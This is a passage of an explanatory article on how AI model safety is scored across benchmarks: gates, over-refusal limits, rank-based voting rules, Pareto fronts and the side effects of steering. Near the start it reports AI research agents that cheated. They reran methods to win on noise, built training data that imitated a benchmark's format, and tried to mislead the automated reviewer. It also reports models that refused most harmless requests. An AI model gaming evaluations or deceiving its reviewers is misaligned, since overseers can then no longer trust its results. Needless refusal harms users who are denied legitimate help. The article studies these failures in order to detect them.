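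A larger repeat with jailbreaks gave a clearer result. There were three teams of eight agents, and each team optimised for a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the headroom on its benchmark, depending on the team. On three related measures that each team had not optimised for, the winners' average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

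These teams also set a pass-or-fail limit on refusing harmless requests. On two of the benchmarks, the methods that failed this limit scored much higher than the methods that passed.

| Benchmark | Headroom closed, rejected for refusing too much | Headroom closed, accepted |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 80.1% | 28.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.2% | 43.1% |

One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the gate required 58% and even model C in the running example answered 10%. Without the gate, the search would have favoured models of this kind.

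### Buying lottery tickets

Chen and colleagues had other AI models check every agent's work, including its written reasoning, for cheating. The checks flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping that noise would raise its score. One agent reasoned that running it again was rational because "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent had tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved methods before training. Some cases involved more than one of these.

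Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because such attempts still tend to show up in Opus 4.8's reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

Noise also inflates the best score in an honest search. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest measured score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison of agents with 28 human researchers. The agents beat the humans' best ideas on all seven behaviours the humans worked on, but the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. A developer can remove the bias from picking the highest score by retesting the finalists on fresh questions, which also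 removes the reward for lucky reruns.

### How much the gate let through

IFEval scores fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every reported method passed the gate. MMLU scores were flat or higher in eight runs, and GSM8K scores were flat or higher in seven. However, GSM8K scores fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking run and by 5 in the social-bias run.

The gate is a lenient test for deterioration. On 200 prompts, each model's confidence interval extends roughly 6 points either side of its score, so two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues state that the gate therefore rules out a collapse but does not show that an ability is unchanged.

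Checking whether two intervals overlap is also less sensitive than testing the difference directly. If both intervals extend $h$ points either side, they separate at a difference of $2h$, but an ordinary test of the difference reaches significance at about $\sqrt{2}\,h$. On the same prompts, using that test would lower the threshold from 11–13 points to about 8–9, and all five of the larger falls would have counted as failures. A paired test could be more sensitive still, because both models answered the same prompts.

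The ten runs are not independent, because they used only five base models and the same 200 IFEval prompts. If the untrained Qwen model happened to get an unusually high score, for example, all three runs that started from it would appear to show a loss. This makes it more likely that all ten scores fell by chance. If the runs were independent and each score was as likely to rise as to fall, the probability would be 1 in 1,024. In the extreme case where runs on the same model always moved together, there would be only five independent results, and the probability that all five fell would be 1 in 32.

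The size of the falls is better evidence than their number. The five larger falls were on four different base models, and each was at least twice its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Because the prompts were shared, the size of the loss on other instructions is less certain.

A plausible cause is that a model trained to ignore pressure added to a question may learn to ignore everything added to it, including harmless instructions about format. One agent pointed this out when describing its method against deception. The agents knew about the gate and planned with it in mind. About 63% of their methods included something to keep the model close to its original behaviour, and one agent left a note for the others recommending an easy way to "buy back capability margin". They seem to have treated some loss of instruction following as acceptable, and the gate let them give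 up about 11 points.

Anthropic's summary of the study says that the agents' fixes improved the benchmarks without degrading capabilities, but also that accepted methods may have harmed abilities nobody measured. The IFEval results point to harm in an ability the study did measure.

A non-inferiority gate with a 5-point margin would have been much harder to pass. If the untrained model followed 70% of the prompts and the test ignored the pairing, a trained model would have had to score about 2.5 points higher than the untrained model on 200 prompts, so none of the ten would have passed. Even the overlap test would need roughly 1,150 prompts to catch a 5-point fall. Chen and colleagues kept the tests small because they had to run them on every submission. A developer could use a small gate like theirs during the search, then run a larger non-inferiority test on the few best methods.

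### Gates on ten behaviours at once

The main study would not have shown whether fixing one behaviour made another worse. In later runs, Chen and colleagues therefore used Petri to score ten safety dimensions together. The list differed somewhat from the main study's and included child safety and harmful uplift (giving real help to someone who wants to cause harm). Twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B.

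The untrained models were already close to the safest rating on most dimensions, so a plain geometric mean would often have been zero. The new score takes the geometric mean over only the dimensions that improved, and multiplies it by the share of dimensions that did. If $c_i$ is the headroom closed in dimension $i$ and $I$ is the set of dimensions where $c_i$ is above zero, then

$$\text{score}=\frac{|I|}{10}\left(\prod_{i\in I}c_i\right)^{1/|I|}$$

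This formula allows trade-offs that the original score did not. A model that closes 40% of the headroom in nine dimensions and collapses in the tenth scores 36, while a model that closes 30% in all ten scores 30. The score can also fall when a dimension improves. If the tenth goes from no change to 1% of headroom closed, the score drops from 36 to 28, and it does not return to 36 until the tenth reaches about 14%. The agents do not seem to have exploited this much, since nine of the ten best accepted submissions for GLM improved every dimension.

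The score needed a gate to block such trades, and Chen and colleagues added four to the existing checks on general abilities:

- *No significant regression* rejected a model if any of the ten dimensions got worse by more than noise could explain.
- *Over-refusal* rejected a model that refused reasonable requests measurably more than before.
- *Awareness of being tested* rejected a model that more often showed signs of recognising the audit, since it might behave well only during tests.
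- *Coherence* rejected a model that produced gibberish, which a judge would otherwise rate as harmless.

The regression gate rejected only two submissions in the GLM run and none in the Qwen run, although harmful uplift scores got worse in 135 of 340 GLM submissions and 51 of 227 Qwen submissions. Noise alone would make an unchanged dimension look worse about half the time, so these counts don't prove real damage. Passing the gate doesn't prove there was no damage either, because the gate was another deterioration test.

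Over-refusal accounted for most of the rejections, 69 of 73 for GLM and 84 of 90 for Qwen. The table shows ratings on a scale from 1 (no unjustified refusal) to 10. A model passed if the lower end of its interval was at or below the limit.

| Submission | Safety score | Over-refusal rating | 95% interval | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, best accepted | 21.61 | 1.047 | 1.024 to 1.071 | 1.024 | Passed |
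| GLM, highest score | 48.02 | 1.871 | 1.719 to 2.028 | 1.024 | Failed |
| Qwen, best accepted | 38.66 | 1.015 | 1.004 to 1.030 | 1.005 | Passed |
| Qwen, highest score rejected only for over-refusal | 42.81 | 1.034 | 1.011 to 1.061 | 1.005 | Failed |

In the GLM run, every submission that scored above the winner's 21.61, up to the top score of 48.02, failed the over-refusal gate. The top-scoring submission was safer than the winner on nine of the ten dimensions, sometimes by a wide margin. On self-harm, for instance, it closed 57.8% of the headroom, compared with the winner's 13.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off was more between overall safety and willingness to help than between different kinds of safety.

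Both winners passed at the edge of the limit. A search that gains points from extra refusals can be expected to end up there, and noise partly determines which submission passes. For GLM, an ordinary test of the difference would probably have found that the winner refused more than the untrained model, whose rating was 1.011. The increase is tiny in practice, equivalent to giving the worst possible refusal in about one more conversation in 250. But the ratings come from adversarial audits, so they may not show how often the model refuses ordinary requests.

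Chen and colleagues applied similar pass-or-fail limits to a much stronger model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. They rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the failures, increased needless refusals or made the model more aware of being tested. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in about 60 hours. The best accepted method used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

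The two figures are less comparable than they look because Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, while the main study used Petri as an independent check. Chen and colleagues also caution that they measured only ten failures, so a model that nearly matches the released model on those may not nearly match its overall alignment.

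## Ranks, votes and Pareto comparisons

A gate needs a margin for every guard domain, and somebody has to justify each margin. Rank-based rules need neither margins nor a common scale, because they use only the order of the models within each domain. Researchers take these rules from *social choice theory*, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and treat each domain as a voter and each model as a candidate.

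### Counting wins

A model's *win rate* in a domain is the share of the other models that it beats there, with a tie counting as half a win. Its *mean win rate* is the average over all domains. With $n$ domains and $k$ models, and with $x_i$ and $y_i$ as the scores of models $X$ and $Y$ in domain $i$,

$$W(X)=\frac{1}{n(k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{Y\ne X}\left([x_i>y_i]+\tfrac{1}{2}[x_i=y_i]\right)$$

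Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting rule, adds up the same wins without dividing by the maximum, so it always produces the same ranking. Here are the wins in the running example.

| Domain | Base | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Answering harmless requests | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
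| Resisting flattery | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Following instructions | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Borda count** | **4.5** | **7** | **10.5** | **8** |
| **Mean win rate** | **0.30** | **0.47** | **0.70** | **0.53** |

Mean win rate ranks B first, although no level-based rule that treats the domains alike does. This can happen because a model's win rate depends on the other models' scores as well as its own.

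But C comes second, ahead of A, because ranks do not record how far a score has fallen. C is last in answering harmless requests, and its win rate would be the same whether it answered none of them or 59%. C's three-point lead over A in honesty counts as much as A's 50-point lead over C in answering harmless requests.

*Pairwise majority* compares two models at a time, and the model that is ahead in more domains wins. B beats both A and C by three domains to two, and beats Base in four domains with one tie. C beats both A and Base by two domains to one, with two ties. The order is B, C, A, Base, the same as under mean win rate.

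B's victory also depends on a one-point lead. It gets three wins for following instructions because it scored 81 and the other three models scored 80. If B had scored 79, C would have the highest mean win rate (0.60, against 0.53 for A and 0.50 for B) and would beat every other model by pairwise majority. That two-point drop would lower B's plain average by only 0.4 points. On tests of 250 fresh prompts, noise would reverse a one-point lead over any one rival about two times in five.

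Evaluators could count differences of a point or two as ties, but B's lead over C would then shrink to 0.60 against 0.57.

### When a third model changes the order of two others

A model's win rate also depends on which other models are in the comparison. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) reported an example from HELM, a large suite of language-model tests from Stanford University that ranked models by mean win rate. The top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether a weaker model, Cohere Medium, was included.

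Entering slightly worse copies of a model raises its mean win rate, because the model beats the copies in every domain while its rivals beat them in only some. Suppose the developer in the running example also enters two copies of C, each a little worse than the last in every domain. C beats both copies in all five domains, but B beats them in only three. C's mean win rate rises to 0.72 and B's falls to 0.66, so C takes first place without any improvement. Pairwise majority is unaffected, because B still beats C by three domains to two.

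Perlitz and colleagues point out that a developer could do this deliberately, though they do not expect it. It can also happen by accident, because companies often release a model in several sizes with similar strengths.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) constructed a case with three models compared on nine tasks, then added a fourth model that is not a near-copy of any other.

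| Tasks | Order of the first three models | Order with the fourth model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Before the new model is added, models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. Model 2 beats the new model on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on six, so model 2 moves ahead by 19 wins to 16. Adding the new model doesn't change the relative order of the first three models on any task.

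Zhang and Hardt tested this on eleven published benchmarks that rank models by win rate. For each benchmark, they ranked the top fifth of the models alone, then searched for a set of the remaining models that would change that ranking the most. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved at least half the greatest possible distance. One benchmark, which rates the look of computer-generated images, had 26 models, so its top fifth was about five. Adding weaker models reversed about four of the ten pairs among those five. These are the worst cases the search found, so an ordinary new entry would usually change the ranking less.

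Rankings based on averages can also change when an evaluator replaces some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the expected gaps between models on that task without changing their order, which has the same effect on the average as giving the task less weight. Zhang and Hardt tried this on the top 100 models of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tests. They could move a model by about 45 places while keeping at least half of the correct answers in every test.

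They also found that benchmarks were less stable when their tasks disagreed more about which models were best. This makes hidden losses harder to catch, because a change that improves some domains and damages others creates this kind of disagreement.

### Arrow's theorem

No rank-based rule can avoid all such problems. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates and two voters, no rule that uses only the voters' rankings can meet all of the following conditions. For models and domains, they are:

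- The rule gives a consistent overall ranking, whatever the rankings in the separate domains.
- If one model ranks above another in every domain, it ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare in each domain, so adding a third model cannot reverse it.
- No single domain always decides the result.

Mean win rate fails the third condition. Pairwise majority meets the third but fails the first, as the nine tasks above show. Model 1 beats model 2 by six tasks to three, model 2 beats model 3 by seven to two, and model 3 beats model 1 by five to four, so no model ranks first.

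The theorem does not cover the plain average, which uses the size of the scores. The average meets all four conditions, but only by assuming that a point means the same thing in every domain.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, but real tests may not produce the combinations that cause problems. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in the rankings under which pairwise majority always gives a consistent ranking and meets the other conditions. They studied HELM's results on MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects. They treated measures of a model's answers, such as accuracy, speed and length, as the voters, rather than separate areas of ability.

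In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. A majority vote across the three measures therefore produces a cycle with no overall winner. Of the 57 subjects, 51 had such a cycle for at least one of the sets of three measures tried.

Three patterns rule out cycles. The first two also require an odd number of voters.

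- *Single-peaked* rankings occur when evaluators can arrange the models along a line so that every measure has one best model and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. A line from small models to large ones might work, with speed highest at one end and accuracy highest near the other.
- *Group-separable* rankings occur when evaluators can split any set of models into two groups, and each measure puts one whole group above the other. The measures may disagree about which group is better.
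- *Distance-restricted* rankings are nearly unanimous. Any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 46.5% of them, at least one pattern held in all 57 subjects, but this depended heavily on the measures. The rankings were single-peaked in every subject for 99% of combinations when all the measures were versions of accuracy, but for 33% when the measures included speed or length.

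So the guarantee is most often available where there is little trade-off between measures. However, pairwise majority often works without these patterns. With one measure of accuracy plus speed and length, it gave a consistent ranking about 81% of the time. Gordienko and colleagues therefore recommend checking for cycles directly. If there is a cycle, evaluators can look for a model that beats all the others. If no model does, they can look for the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, 40 gave a consistent ranking and 21 more had an overall winner. For 18 of the other 19, the method produced a shortlist smaller than the full set.

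A consistent ranking may still not be sensible. In the running example, pairwise majority gives a consistent order that puts C above both A and Base.

### How many tasks a developer must rig

Rank-based rules make one kind of manipulation harder. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model in first place. They treat this as *shift bribery*, a problem from election theory in which an outsider pays voters to move a favoured candidate up their rankings without changing the order of the others. Training a model on a task has the same effect on that task's ranking.

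Their calculations rest on several assumptions:

- Every other model's scores stay fixed.
- The chosen model's scores never fall on the tasks it trains on, and stay the same on all the others.
- The cost of training on a task does not depend on how much the score improves.

In their experiments, the model gets a perfect score on each task it trains on.

For the plain average, the best strategy is to start with the tasks where the model has the most room to improve. Let $m$ be the number of tasks, $\Delta$ the gap between the model's average and the leader's, and $G_{(1)}\ge G_{(2)}\ge\dots\ge G_{(m)}$ the largest possible gains on each task, in descending order. The number of tasks needed is

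$$k_{\text{mean}}=\min\left\{k:\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}G_{(i)}\ \ge\ m\,\Delta\right\}$$

Suppose the developer wants Base to beat A, B and C. Under the average, Base can do this by improving in one domain. Its average is 9 points below A's, so it needs 45 more points in total, and its score of 50 for refusing harmful requests could rise by 50. Under mean win rate, Base needs to improve in two domains. Perfect scores in honesty and refusing harmful requests would raise Base to 10.5 wins and lower B to 8.5.

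Finding the smallest set of tasks is harder under mean win rate because the same set has to work against every rival at once. Gordienko and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every possible benchmark. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, since standard software found exact solutions for the benchmarks they studied.

They repeated the calculation, promoting each model in turn. The table shows the median number of tasks needed across 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

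| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A likely reason for the difference is that a perfect score on a task can be far above the leader's, and averaging lets that surplus make up for weaker results elsewhere. Under mean win rate, first place on a task is worth the same however large the lead. If the leader already beats nearly every model on nearly every task, a rival has to do the same to catch up.

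These medians describe typical models, but developers whose models are already near the top have the most to gain. Gordienko and colleagues also counted the models that could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer. On MMLU, this was 14% of models under the mean and 5% under mean win rate. Of the 22 models, that is three under the mean and one under mean win rate, which must be the existing leader. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share was 0.98% under the mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority, so mean win rate has no clear advantage over pairwise majority for models near the top of that benchmark.

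Because these results assume that training never harms other tasks, they measure resistance to narrow gains, where a developer raises a few scores and leaves the rest alone, but not resistance to trades, where raising some scores lowers others. The calculation for Base, for example, assumed that it could learn to refuse every harmful request and still answer as many harmless ones as before, whereas C's nearly identical gain came with a collapse in its answers to harmless requests. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that training on leaked test data can lower scores on other tasks.

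When there are many domains, a large loss in one of them lowers a model's mean win rate only slightly. If a model drops from first to last in one of MMLU's 57 subjects, its mean win rate falls by less than 2 percentage points. Averaging the scores also limits the effect of a loss in one domain, but unlike mean win rate, the average always falls further when the loss is larger.

### HELM's return to averages

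HELM originally used mean win rate because its tests had different units, which made averaging their scores doubtful. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, switched to mean score in March 2025 with HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard of five tests, saying that mean win rate depends on which models are in the comparison and that small differences in scores can reverse ranks. Later HELM leaderboards also rank by mean score, including *HELM Arabic* (2025), which covers seven Arabic-language tests.

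Both reasons match problems in the running example, where two near-copies or a two-point change put C first. But returning to averages also brought back the problem of scale. Four of the five tests measure accuracy as a proportion. In the fifth, WildBench, AI judges rate conversations from 1 to 10, and HELM converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. One point on the judges' scale therefore counts as much as 11 percentage points of accuracy on another test.

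Gains on one test could again offset weaker results on the others. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean of 0.679, which Stanford CRFM attributed mainly to its high score in competition mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 0.674 and had the best results on two of the other four tests. Different models led on the remaining two.

Gordienko and colleagues argue that resistance to rigging should also count when designers choose a rule, which favours mean win rate. The choice depends on which risk is greater. Training on the test is more of a concern for a public leaderboard with strong commercial incentives than for a developer comparing private versions of one model, where the bigger concern is near-copies, since most candidates will be just that. HELM's choice is unlikely to change soon, because the project entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford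 CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* documentation.

### Pareto dominance

Evaluators can also decline to rank models whose strengths lie in different domains. One model *Pareto-dominates* another if it scores at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of models that no other model dominates.

B dominates Base because it scores higher in four domains and the same in the fifth. No other pair in the running example has a dominant model, so A, B and C are all on the Pareto front.

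C is on the Pareto front because it has the highest score for honesty, and it would stay there even if it answered no harmless requests. Any model that is strictly best in one domain is on the front, however badly it scores in the others. So a claim that a new model is "Pareto optimal" among its competitors does not rule out a collapse in some domain.

Dominance is much more demanding when it is used to compare models with the baseline. If a developer accepts only models that dominate Base, B passes and A and C fail, as they would under a regression penalty with an unlimited λ. Noise is a problem for this rule, as for any rule that forbids every fall, because it can make a score appear to fall when the model has not become worse.

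The front also becomes less selective as the number of domains grows. If 20 models had independent random scores in five domains, on average about 14 would be on the front, and with dozens of domains nearly all would be.

### Hypervolume

*Hypervolume* reduces a whole front to one number. The evaluator picks a *reference point*, which is a minimum score for each domain, and measures the region that lies above the reference point and at or below at least one of the models. If $S$ is the set of models, $s_i$ is a model's score in domain $i$ and $r_i$ is the reference score there, then

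$$HV(S)=\text{volume of}\ \bigcup_{s\in S}\,[r_1,s_1]\times[r_2,s_2]\times\dots\times[r_n,s_n]$$

With two domains, each model's scores define a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover together. Here the width is the score for refusing harmful requests, the height is the score for answering harmless ones, and the reference point is zero for both. A's rectangle is 90 by 60, B's is 58 by 90 and C's is 99 by 10. Together they cover 7,230 square points, 90 of which only C covers.

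C's contribution is small but positive. Adding a model to the set never lowers the hypervolume, so a method that produces several models does not lower its score by including one that refuses almost everything.

For a single model, hypervolume is the product of the amounts by which its scores exceed the reference point. With the reference point at zero, it ranks models exactly as the geometric mean does, but a different reference point can change the order. In the two-domain example, A beats B by 5,400 to 5,220. If the evaluator raises the reference score for answering harmless requests from 0 to 10, B wins by 4,640 to 4,500.

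A model that falls below the reference point in any domain scores zero, so an evaluator can use the reference point as a gate. If the reference point is 5 points below Base in all five domains, A and C score zero because both fall well below the reference point of 85 in answering harmless requests. Base scores $5^5=3{,}125$ and B scores 42,900. That is a sensible result, but if the reference point were exactly at Base's scores, B would score zero too. It made no gain in answering harmless requests, so one of the five factors in its product would be zero.

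### Do multi-task optimisers improve the front?

The Pareto front is central to a dispute in multi-task learning. The simplest way to train one network on several tasks is *scalarization*, which minimises a weighted sum of the tasks' errors. Because tasks can pull the network's parameters in different directions, researchers have designed optimisers that adjust each task's influence during training. They usually report an improvement in Δm, the mean relative change from single-task networks. But a method can raise Δm by moving to another point on the same front, which improves one task and worsens another. A developer could make that kind of move by changing scalarization's weights.

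Two papers in 2022 argued that the special optimisers offered little beyond this. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin and colleagues found that a plain, equally weighted sum matched or beat the special optimisers when combined with standard techniques for stabilising training and preventing overfitting. They suggested that the special optimisers work partly because they also prevent overfitting. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin and colleagues found in large experiments on language and vision tasks that the special optimisers did no better than ordinary training with well-chosen weights and settings.

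One reply concerns models that no set of weights can find. Suppose three models have the following scores in two domains.

| Model | First domain | Second domain | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Q | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| R | 30 | 90 | 60 |

All three are on the front, but Q never has the highest weighted average, because either P or R averages at least 60 whatever the weights. A developer who wants a balanced model would therefore miss Q by tuning weights, but would find it by choosing the model with the highest minimum score.

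In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu and colleagues (2023) proved that scalarization generally cannot reach the whole Pareto front when the models are linear and too small to fit every task perfectly. The points it misses tend to be balanced ones. They also reported experiments in which special optimisers found balanced solutions that scalarization did not. Their proof does not cover the large non-linear networks in the 2022 experiments, so both sets of results can be right.

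A more practical objection is that finding good weights takes a lot of computation when there are many tasks. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer and colleagues (2023) accepted scalarization as a strong method and proposed an automated search that adjusts the weights during training.

A fair comparison therefore needs several models from each method, trained with different weights or settings and tuned with equal effort. It also needs repeated runs, because differences between random starts as large as those in the CityScapes results above could easily make a point appear to move beyond the front. If the new method's models dominate some of the scalarized models in repeated runs, and no scalarized model dominates any of them, the method has probably improved the front.

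## Domains the score does not cover

On the five scored domains, Model B dominates Base, passes the gates and has no regression to penalise. If B had also become more biased, or more likely to recommend its maker's products, its score would be the same under every rule. Developers who change one behaviour often change others they weren't thinking about, and tests of knowledge and reasoning seldom detect these side effects.

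### Side effects of steering

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) applied five steering methods, which alter a model's internal activations, to three small open models. They targeted two kinds of hallucination, two kinds of bias, and refusal, one at a time. For refusal, they tried to make the models comply with harmful requests, which shows how easily an attacker could do the same. After each intervention, they tested the model in nine areas of safety, using 18 datasets.

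They report two numbers. With scores from 0 to 1, $b_d$ and $x_d$ as the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering, $P$ as the target datasets and $O$ as all the others,

$$\text{effectiveness}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\frac{x_d-b_d}{1-b_d}\qquad\qquad\text{entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d\in O}(x_d-b_d)^2}$$

Effectiveness is the mean headroom closed in the target. Entanglement is the root-mean-square change everywhere else, in raw points. Dividing effectiveness by entanglement gives a ratio for comparing methods. The results for the running example are below, with both numbers in percent.

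| Model | Effectiveness | Entanglement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83.8 | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| B | 15.5 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| C | 96.5 | 46.2 | 2.1 |

The order is sensible, but B's entanglement comes entirely from improvements. B gained 5 points in resisting flattery and 1 in following instructions, and squaring treats those gains like losses of the same size. B would have had a better ratio if its scores in both domains had stayed the same. Noise also adds to entanglement. On tests of 250 fresh prompts, an unchanged model would show about 2.5 points of entanglement, nearly as much as B.

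Ignoring the sign of a change makes more sense for political views, where a shift in either direction is unwanted. Steering against hallucination shifted models' political answers by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands, got worse by up to 76%. Removing refusals lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%.

These are the worst cases among many combinations of method, model and target. The social tests have only about 110 prompts each, and GPT-4o graded the answers, so Siu and colleagues treat those results as trends. The averages show the same pattern. Social behaviours and moral and political judgement moved by more than 10 points on Llama and about 5 on the other two models, while reasoning moved by less than 2. A developer who checked only reasoning would have missed most of the change.

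### Flat knowledge scores, large changes in refusal

A *persona vector* is a steering direction for a trait such as sycophancy. In *preventative steering*, developers add the vector while fine-tuning a model on data that would otherwise teach it the trait, then remove the vector before using the model. The vector supplies the trait during training, so the model's parameters should absorb less of it. Earlier work recommended this approach because it preserved scores on MMLU, a knowledge test.

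In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) also looked at refusals. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark after training on hallucination data.

| Model | No steering | Strongest steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | −39.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | −67.9 |
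| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | −84.9 |

MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across the steering strengths. Hallucination fell much less than compliance did. At the strongest setting, hallucination was still at 70% or more in all three models, and most of the change in refusals had happened while it was above 96%.

This side effect may not be an improvement over the original models. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of the harmful requests after training on hallucination data and only 8% after training on sycophancy data. The hallucination data had apparently eroded its refusals, and steering may mostly have prevented that. Tang and colleagues did not run the safety tests on the original models, so we don't know whether the steered models were safer. They also did not test refusals of harmless requests, and a flat MMLU score doesn't rule out a move towards model C.

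Under sycophancy steering, the two safety benchmarks gave different results. On Llama, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on the unsafe half of XSTest. Chance could explain both changes. The fall on XSTest is about four prompts, and the rise on HarmBench is six if the test had 159 prompts, which fits the published percentages. The difference is clearer on the larger Qwen model, where compliance began and ended at 48% on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest, or about 34 more of the 200 unsafe prompts. A developer who checked for harmful compliance only with HarmBench would have missed that rise.

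### Fewer false answers, weaker refusals

Reducing hallucination can also push refusals the other way. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues trained a small add-on to make Llama-3-8B give false answers, then applied it in reverse to make the model more truthful.

| Strength of reversed steering | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongREJECT |
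|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

A developer who scored only truthfulness would choose the strongest setting. If the developer also scored refusals on AdvBench, that setting would lower the plain average of the two scores from 57 to 26. Here, adding the missing domain helps more than any refinement of the scoring rule. It isn't always enough, though, because the mean relative change would still be about +3%. Truthfulness started so low that its relative gain would outweigh the loss in refusals.

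Mahmoud and colleagues trace the trade-off to attention heads, components that move information between words. Some heads affect both false answers and refusals, and when the researchers disabled 20 of them, attacks succeeded much more often. Two published methods for making models more truthful also weakened refusals.

Steering against hallucination strengthened refusals in one study and weakened them in another. The studies applied steering at different stages and started from different baselines, which may explain the difference. A developer working on hallucination should test refusals without assuming which way they will change.

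### Edited facts and lost abilities

Researchers who edit facts in language models made a similar discovery. The specificity measure in the edit score described earlier checks for damage only to facts close to the edited one. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu et al., 2024) tested four editing methods on three models and eight kinds of task. It found that the methods had difficulty inserting new facts without damaging abilities such as reasoning and answering questions. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, also from 2024, found that a single edit could ruin a model.

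Some of the damage was avoidable. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the edits that disabled models to an irregularity in the published code for ROME, one of the main editing methods, and removed the irregularity. But researchers could do this only after someone had tested abilities that the edit score does not cover, as *EngramEdit* and *Moir* now do.

### Rewarding only the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an economic theory of why this happens with employees. One of its examples is teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for test scores makes teachers put more effort into basic skills and less into everything else.

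Suppose a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills and $t_2$ into creative thinking, at a personal cost of

$$C(t_1,t_2)=\tfrac12 t_1^2+\tfrac12 t_2^2+\tfrac12 t_1t_2-9(t_1+t_2)$$

The last term means that the teacher enjoys some work even without a bonus. The term before it means that effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring. With no bonus, the teacher puts 6 units into each task. With a bonus of 3 per unit of basic skills, the teacher puts 10 units into basic skills and 4 into creative thinking.

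If a unit of basic skills is worth 10 to the school and a unit of creative thinking is worth 20, the total value is 180 with or without the bonus. If a unit of creative thinking is worth 30, the bonus lowers the total value from 240 to 220, even though test scores rise by two thirds.

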